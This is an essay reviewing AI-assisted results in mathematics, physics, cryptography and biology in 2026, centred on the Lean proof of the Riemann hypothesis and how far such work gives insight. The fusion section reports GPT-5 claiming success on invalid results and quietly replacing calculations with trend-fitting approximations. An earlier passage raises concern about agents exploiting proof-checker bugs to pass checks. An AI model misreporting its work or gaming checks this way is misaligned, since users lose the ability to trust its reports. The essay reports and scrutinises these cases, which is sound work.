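Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask of any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement, rather than a subtly altered one? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

Volunteers answered all four within about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it. Somebody wrote a separate file that only stated the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

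Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner knew of no agent that had done so unasked, but had just built con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer and accepted them all.

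Buzzard's first question is the only one that a computer can't settle. Somebody has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what Riemann meant. That was easy in this case, because the definition was already in Mathlib and takes only a couple of lines. By that definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is a negative even number or 1. The negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros. The number 1 needs an exception because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

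Combined with older Lean code, the proof also yields Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a whole number's divisors can be and is true only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so deriving it would probably have exposed a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which do for primes in a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … what the zeta function does for all primes. Many people call this statement the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but others use that name for a still unproved claim about much broader families of functions. Thousands of published theorems assume one version or another. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved became unconditional immediately, even though nobody could yet explain why those versions are true. These newly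 unconditional theorems are the best answer to Bessis's claim that an unintelligible proof adds nothing.

Verifying a formal proof does not verify the written argument that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof published alongside it. Readers therefore could not rely on the Lean certificate as a check on the written proof.

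On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof of the generalized hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. The 940-page proof was meant for people to read, and an expert had been going through it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had found problems in it using AI models. It would be odd to prefer Masullo's draft as a proof because people can follow it, though a flawed human argument may still teach its readers something, as Thurston's incomplete ones did.

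### Making the proof readable

Alpöge tried to produce a prose version, but the draft he and Claude wrote passed 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim itself. At 100 pages a day, a specialist would need almost seven years just to read it.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. He had 164 pages by the day after the release and 265 by the day after that. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates taken from existing theorems. The main inequality rests on thirteen further statements, none of which the guide proves outright. A reader can therefore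 learn how the argument is structured, but has to trust the Lean code for the main inequality.

The code shrank much faster than anyone could read it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the short edition passed every check the next day, including a run through six kernels. This is relevant to Bessis's argument because making a sprawling formal proof compact is close to the ability he rated barely above zero in April. But the shorter code still doesn't explain the proof, and even the short edition has 794 files and is probably denser line by line than the original.

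In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that an idealized fluid without friction can reach infinite speed. The second was the proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Its strategy was clear and fairly predictable (compute an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby), but someone still had to write it up properly. The Riemann proof came last because, on a first look, it seemed to use the full power of several of the deepest modern theories in the subject.

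In Tao's ranking, understanding is a matter of degree and can increase after the proof. De Toffoli and Duede are stricter. In their view, mathematicians want a proof to be both logically valid and intelligible, and an answer that is only valid is not yet a solution. In the past, valid proofs were nearly always intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without grasping the ideas behind it. They were writing in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but the Riemann proof fits their description better.

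The Riemann hypothesis seems to be solved, since several independent programs have confirmed every step of the proof, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for it, says that it wants proofs because they bring understanding as well as certainty. On 20 November, the world gained a fact and one idea that a specialist can state in a sentence. Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the other ideas would take years. Alpöge plans talks and a proper write-up, and expects the argument to become much simpler.

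Writing a proof in prose doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. In August, Alpöge announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can do calculus with complex numbers consistently all over it. The proof is a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford geometer and one of First Proof's organizers, called the paper "so poorly written" that its style was itself an obstacle.

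### Five pages on invariant subspaces

Less than two weeks after the Riemann proof, Anthropic posted a much shorter paper, five pages long and signed by Claude. It settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounts in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation sends it into itself. In any space of finitely many dimensions (at least two), if the coordinates are complex numbers, every linear operation has an invariant subspace of this kind. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every linear operation on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, also has one, provided that it never stretches vectors by more than some fixed factor. Some of these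 operations leave no single line in place. One moves every entry of an infinite list one position along and puts a zero at the front. But it sends every list that begins with a zero to another such list, so it still has an invariant subspace.

Claude's paper gives an operation that has none. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

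A specialist can, with effort, read the five-page invariant subspace paper and see how the operation works. They can then ask which feature of it destroys the invariant subspaces, and whether a small change would restore them. Older theorems guarantee invariant subspaces for several large classes of operations, so the example must lie outside all of them, which shows where those theorems stop. Nobody can yet study the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof this way. A five-page proof can also be obscure, but this one shows that results found by AI need not be unreadable. If an insight must be something people can understand, the invariant subspace paper is a much better example than the Riemann proof, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous.

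### What an open problem is for

Some mathematicians objected to the October release more because it took away open problems than because they couldn't understand the proofs. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that open problems are a resource mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries. They give a field its structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Wilton compared the release to a tsunami that left no time to prepare, and expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months.

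Tao had made a similar point about fluids on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He noted that a solution would hardly change weather forecasting or other practical work, because engineers already know how well their simulations perform. Much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

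Bessis argues that because credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first, a correct proof by a machine leaves hardly anyone with a reason to find one that people could learn from. He had seen this on a small scale when he announced a theorem on a conference slide but never wrote it up, and found that no one else had an incentive to do so. After Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof, Patrick Massot, an expert on formal mathematics, warned that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland".

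The Riemann proof is some evidence against this fear. Rubinstein started his guide at once, without waiting for a prize, and volunteers spent days of computing time on the checks. But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics. A result that only twenty people care about may sit unexplained in OpenAI's files for a long time.

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" roughly as they have rewarded the proof of an open problem. This seems sensible, though an explanation is harder to judge than a proof, and models may soon write good explanations.

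Nicholas Williams, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, accepted that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart. Williams was sad about this but pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place".

### Can models choose good questions?

In 2025, Thomas Wolf said that the hard part of science is asking the question. The successes of 2026 are little evidence of whether models can do this, because people had posed nearly all the problems. Google's Gemini picked 500 interesting conjectures from the catalogue of integer sequences, but people had already written them down.

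The most direct evidence comes from research on AI safety. In August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Coin tosses would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs they would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

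The models had become much better at mathematics over the same months without any sign of better judgement on this test. But the test bears on mathematics only indirectly. A proposal in AI safety is a plan for experiments, and its value depends on practical matters that a conjecture doesn't involve. The human figure also suggests that experts disagree fairly often. Choosing the better of two proposals is also a different skill from thinking of a good one.

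Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, mostly research on trends in AI, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

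None of this work was in mathematics. Some of these faults matter less when a model is looking for a proof, because Lean rejects bad attempts and the model can try again, but no such program can reject a conjecture for being dull. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious handicap for a system that had to decide which of its own questions were worth asking.

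## Evidence from physics, biology and AI research

Mathematics supplied most of the evidence in 2026, in large part because mathematicians can start checking a proof as soon as it is written, and a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. A claim about cells or stars needs an experiment or observation, which can take months or years, and other researchers then have to repeat it. According to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, validating a hypothesis from an AI system can take decades.

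In an empirical science, a new insight is best defined as an unpublished hypothesis that then passes a test it could have failed. Novelty alone is worth very little, because a model can write a hundred unpublished hypotheses in a few minutes. Producing a well-tested hypothesis that was already in print counts only as finding it in the literature.

A machine had met this definition long before Altman's essay. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a system that generated hypotheses about yeast from a computer model, designed experiments, ran them with robotic equipment and interpreted the results. Adam identified twelve genes responsible for catalysing particular reactions in yeast. Like FunSearch, however, it was not a general-purpose system.

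### Black holes and cosmic strings

Theoretical physicists can check a calculation much as mathematicians check a proof, but only observation can show whether what they calculated exists.

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Pro on a result of his own about rotating black holes. In general relativity, a steady outside pull does not deform a black hole. Physicists often trace this to hidden symmetries in the equation for static waves around it:

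∂<sub>*r*</sub>[Δ ∂<sub>*r*</sub>ψ] + ∂<sub>*x*</sub>[(1 − *x*²) ∂<sub>*x*</sub>ψ] = 0, where Δ = *r*² − 2*Mr* + *a*²

Here ψ is the wave, *r* is a measure of distance from the centre and *x* is the cosine of the angle from the axis of rotation. *M* is the black hole's mass and *a* measures its spin. A symmetry is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had found three symmetries that were far from obvious, but the model did not have the paper describing them.

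When first asked the black hole question, GPT-5 Pro reasoned for about five minutes and wrongly answered that there were only trivial symmetries. Lupsasca then started a new conversation and asked the same question about flat space, with no black hole. The model answered correctly in ten minutes. When he repeated the black hole question in that conversation, the model found all three symmetries in 18 minutes, according to his section of the collection by Bubeck and colleagues.

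The warm-up was a bigger hint than it looks. Substituting *z* = (*r* − *M*)*x* and ρ² = Δ(1 − *x*²) turns the black hole equation exactly into the flat one, so the flat equation's symmetries only need to be converted using the same substitution. Lupsasca thinks the model may have used a substitution of this kind. Finding it takes some skill, but he chose the warm-up already knowing the answer, so the model's result was a rediscovery. A physicist who did not know the answer might have believed the model's first reply.

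Robert Scherrer, also at Vanderbilt, asked a question that nobody had answered. Cosmic strings are hypothetical thread-like defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples. Scherrer and his student David Storm had found numerically that the power at the *n*th multiple does not fall in proportion to 1/*n*², as theorists had argued. After about six months of work, Scherrer confirmed this by calculation, but only for square loops and even *n*. In that case, for large *n*, the power is proportional to

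(ln(π*n*) + γ) / *n*²

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

Scherrer asked GPT-5 Pro about odd *n*. He stopped the first attempt after several hours without an answer. He tried again, this time mentioning his earlier paper, and after 40 minutes the model had derived the same formula for large odd *n*. Scherrer had split the integral into three pieces and found a separate trick for each, whereas GPT-5 Pro expanded it in standard families of functions. He had suspected that such a solution existed but had never found it. The model also gave a correction for small *n* that was new to him, of about 4% when *n* is 1.

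The formula was new and agreed with the numerical work. Scherrer had expected this formula, and he wrote that only the general case, for loops of other shapes, would be important enough to justify a paper. The formula describes radiation from cosmic strings, which nobody has observed and which may not exist.

### A formula for gluons

The strongest result in physics came in February 2026 and concerned the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. A scattering amplitude determines the probability that a given set of incoming particles will produce a given set of outgoing ones. Physicists calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the process can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the sum sometimes reduces to a very simple expression.

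Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which is the direction of its spin relative to its motion. If exactly one gluon has minus helicity, a standard argument gives an amplitude of zero in the simplest approximation, which leaves out diagrams with loops. Each term in the amplitude for *n* gluons contains *n* polarization vectors, one per gluon, and each vector is multiplied by another of these vectors or by a momentum. One can choose the vectors so that all their products with one another are zero. A nonzero term would then need *n* momenta, one for each vector, but the diagrams supply at most *n* − 2, so every term is zero.

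Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, exploit a gap in this argument. The convenient choice of vectors fails when the momenta are "half-collinear", meaning roughly that half of the numbers describing each momentum line up with those of all the others. In ordinary spacetime, real momenta cannot do this unless the other half lines up too, but they can in a mathematical version with two dimensions of time and two of space. There the amplitude can be non-zero. For four gluons, apart from standard factors, it is half the sum of two terms that are each +1 or −1, so it is always −1, 0 or 1. The formula for six gluons already has 32 terms.

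If a single minus gluon comes in and all the others go out, the terms simplify, and in each case up to six gluons their sum reduces to one product. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula for any number of gluons, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The physicists checked it by hand and confirmed that it has properties such an amplitude should have. For example, as the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the formula reduces to a multiple of the formula for the remaining gluons.

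The paper lists Kevin Weil as an author "on behalf of OpenAI". Weil, an OpenAI vice president, had wrongly announced ten new solutions to Erdős problems in October, but this time it is clear who did what. Guevara and colleagues credit the models with the formula and its proof, while the physicists themselves seem to have found the gap in the old argument. Guessing a general formula from small cases and proving it is a substantial contribution, comparable to the AI solutions of Erdős problems from the same winter.

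*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The five-graviton amplitude has 44 terms when written out, but in one special region it is a product of three factors. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeated the argument that these amplitudes generally vanish and mentioned the half-collinear case as the exception. No collider can test the formula directly, because particles in a real experiment do not move in a spacetime with two time dimensions. Guevara and colleagues hope the formula will help explain a puzzle in a simplified version of the theory, but they write that its role in the full theory is not yet understood.

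### A fusion model in six hours

Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used GPT-5 Pro for work closer to everyday research. In one approach to fusion, a capsule of heavy hydrogen implodes until its centre is hot enough to burn, and the burning must then spread into the colder, denser fuel around it. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise between the two regions for the burning to spread fastest. With GPT-5's help, he built a simplified model in which the fuel does not move, ran it for many density profiles and worked out a theoretical explanation for the best ones.

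Spears spent about six hours on this and estimated that it would otherwise have taken six person-months, "a compression of about a factor of 1000". But six months of full-time work is a little under 1,000 hours, so the saving is about 160-fold. The factor gets close to 1,000 only if nights and weekends are counted. Even a 160-fold saving would be extraordinary, though it depends on Spears's guess, because nobody did the work without AI for comparison.

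GPT-5 wrote working code in minutes. It was much worse at finding conditions in which the simulation showed anything, and it produced empty, noisy or invalid results while "claiming that glory had been achieved". Spears also caught it replacing detailed calculations, without telling him, with approximations that followed the trend he wanted. It was good at fixing such problems once he pointed them out, but he warned that users need enough expertise to notice them.

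At least one error seems to have survived. In the model, the density at a distance *d* into the ramp rises in proportion to *sd* + *cd*², and most of the best profiles have a negative *c*, so the density rises fastest at the start and then levels off. The printed explanation depends on the opposite shape, a gentle rise followed by a steep one, which is supposed to let helium nuclei from the fusion reactions warm the fuel ahead of the burn. The code, which the collection prints as complete, also leaves out this warming, although the text describes it. Perhaps Spears ran a different version. Still, he took the match between the simulation and the explanation as evidence that GPT-5 had not misled him, and the match is too weak to show that.

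Spears did not claim that the process was novel. His case is good evidence that a model can speed up an expert's work, but poor evidence of a new insight into fusion.

### Tests that a computer can run

Some empirical claims are nearly as easy to check as proofs, because a program can test them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

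*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES attack is a subtler gain in speed, which a Lean proof can help confirm once an expert has checked the formal statement.

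On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how original the work is. However, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

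AI research has the same advantage, since an AI agent can train a small model, measure the result and try again without waiting for a laboratory. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, openly available models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

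This is the best evidence in the section that AI can outdo specialists at inventing something that has to work in practice. But the problems suited the agents, because somebody had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. This gave the agents a score to improve, as AlphaEvolve has. A method can also raise a score without anyone learning why the fault arises, and a fix for a small model may not work on a large one.

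The result also seems at odds with *TASTE*, from the same month, in which the best model could barely tell the better of two AI safety proposals from the worse. The two findings are compatible if a score can replace judgement, because an agent that can try every idea does not need to know in advance which is best. In biology, an agent does need to choose well in advance, because each trial may take weeks and use up scarce cells.

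### An explanation for a T-cell experiment

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had an unexplained result from several years earlier. Unutmaz's team had briefly exposed human T cells, a kind of immune cell, to 2-DG, a glucose-like compound that interferes with cells' use of glucose. Two weeks after the team washed the drug out, the cultures contained many more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation.

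Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure from the experiment. The model's answer, which took 17 minutes, was that a shortage of energy could not be the whole explanation, because low glucose alone had a weaker effect than 2-DG. The answer also included a second effect of 2-DG, which disrupts the attachment of sugar chains to proteins. One of those proteins is the receptor for IL-2, a signal that normally holds back the development of Th17 cells. Unutmaz found this convincing and wrote that the team, despite their expertise, had not thought of it.

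GPT-5 Pro proposed adding mannose, a sugar that restores the chains without restoring the use of glucose. If the extra Th17 cells then disappeared, the loss of the chains had probably caused them. The team had already done this experiment, and the result matched the prediction. However, they had described it in a preprint, and Unutmaz acknowledged that the model might have had access to it. The mannose result also supports only the first half of the explanation. The team had not done the experiments that would show whether IL-2 was involved.

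Contamination is less of a worry for a second prediction. Unutmaz asked how a short exposure to 2-DG would affect T cells engineered to attack lymphoma, a blood cancer. GPT-5 Pro predicted that they would kill more cancer cells over three days, and the team's unpublished data showed that killing did improve. Unutmaz called the prediction nearly perfect and thought the model had done enough to be a co-author.

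But "more" was one of only two or three possible answers, and Unutmaz had just given the model strong evidence for it. The evidence was that 2-DG reduces two receptors that restrain T cells. In cells never exposed to their target, the share carrying both receptors fell from about 94% to 0.8%, though it fell less sharply in the more experienced cells that the prediction concerned. The IL-2 hypothesis is more interesting because specialists had missed it, but it was also the part that still needed testing.

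### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

A better-known case has the same design. José Penadés of Imperial College London studies stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one species of bacteria to another. They travel inside protein shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI can make its own shell but not the tail that a phage uses to attach to a bacterium, and each type of tail attaches to only some species. Penadés wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had spread to so many species.

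Penadés's team had worked out the answer but not published it when he put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Two days later it returned five hypotheses. The first, that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, matched the team's finding. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

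BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the tool could not have found the answer because the research was unpublished. The final result was unpublished, but the article leaves out how much the system had to work with. The system received the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* also lists "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources. Yet Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe what it received as "only minimal background information". Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published in different places and that the system put them together.

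In 2023, the team still believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and only later learned that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it did not account for a restriction that the experts took for granted. If so, its success was partly luck, though people have made discoveries that way too. The hypothesis was close to published work, but the people who knew that work best took some time to reach it.

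The contrast between two days and a decade is also misleading because much of the team's time went into experiments, without which nobody would have known that the first of the five hypotheses was right. Like First Proof's questions in mathematics, this was a test with a hidden answer, so success added no new result. The other hypotheses may contribute more new results, since some of them opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

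Co-Scientist has also suggested new uses for existing drugs. In laboratory tests, its suggestions led researchers to several compounds that killed acute myeloid leukaemia cells at very low concentrations, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and Edison Publish AI ‘Scientist’ Systems as Edison Seals Incyte Deal*. The hypotheses came before the experiments, as the definition of an empirical insight requires. But many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

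### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization, applied a similar approach to blindness. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system of language-model agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the data. They asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of sight loss. In this disease, a layer of cells behind the retina becomes worse at engulfing and clearing debris.

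Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs, and Robin chose to look for drugs that make the cells engulf more material. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs. Researchers tested the top five, and one, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, worked. Robin then recommended measuring how this drug changed gene activity in the cells. The measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, which Ghareeb and colleagues consider a possible new drug target.

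In a second round, researchers tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's analysis found that it increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an effect, but their estimates differ so much that the larger figure should not be quoted without the smaller one. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that analysts must choose which cells to count, and that Robin's analyses vary from run to run.

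The researchers call ripasudil "a novel treatment", which is premature for a drug tested only on cells in a dish. The cells were engulfing fluorescent beads, which the researchers used because they were easier to get than natural debris. The hypothesis seems to be new for this disease, but it is close to earlier work. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Robin's search had found a paper showing that the first drug improved engulfing in the same kind of cell.

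The claim that no earlier system had automated every stage of research also needs qualifying. By 2010, Adam had generated hypotheses, run the experiments and interpreted the results, although it worked from a model of yeast and did not read papers. People carried out all of Robin's experiments. Agents can take over more of the process in some fields. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system in which a master agent directs other agents through an entire study with human participants.

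Nature published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on the same day in May 2026, along with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" (Nature Asia, 2026). Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called the hypotheses "largely straightforward", since most suggested that one drug would work for one disease. That description seems fair. Such hypotheses are modest examples of insight, even though they can save people's sight.

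Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse, has a larger system called Kosmos. Particle.news reports that the drugmaker Incyte agreed to use it throughout its research and development. The deal shows that a company with money at stake expects Kosmos to be useful, but not that Kosmos has discovered anything.

### How long a drug takes

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the most advanced test of an AI hypothesis in medicine. Insilico Medicine's software picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed a molecule to block it. People made the molecule, tested it in the laboratory and ran the early trials. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026 in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects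 approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

If the drug works, AI will deserve credit for two central ideas, the target and the molecule. But those ideas are years older than Altman's essay and will probably not be confirmed before late 2029. If a model had an equally good idea in 2026, confirming it would take about as long.

The evidence from outside mathematics is much weaker, partly because of timing. Penadés ran his test in 2024 and the Robin preprint came out in May 2025, so neither result can show that a new capability arrived in 2026, even though Nature published both papers that year. The physics results are more secure, mainly because the best of them are derivations that people can check like proofs. Outside mathematics there is also no count of failures like the one for the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom chose in advance. Most of the reports come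 from the systems' developers or from scientists who were pleased with the results.

None of this is good evidence that the models of late 2026 are bad at biology. Most of the published cases used GPT-5 or earlier systems, and AI results in mathematics changed greatly between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Biology experiments also take time. If a model proposed the right mechanism for a disease in October, researchers may still have been growing the cells for the first experiment in December.
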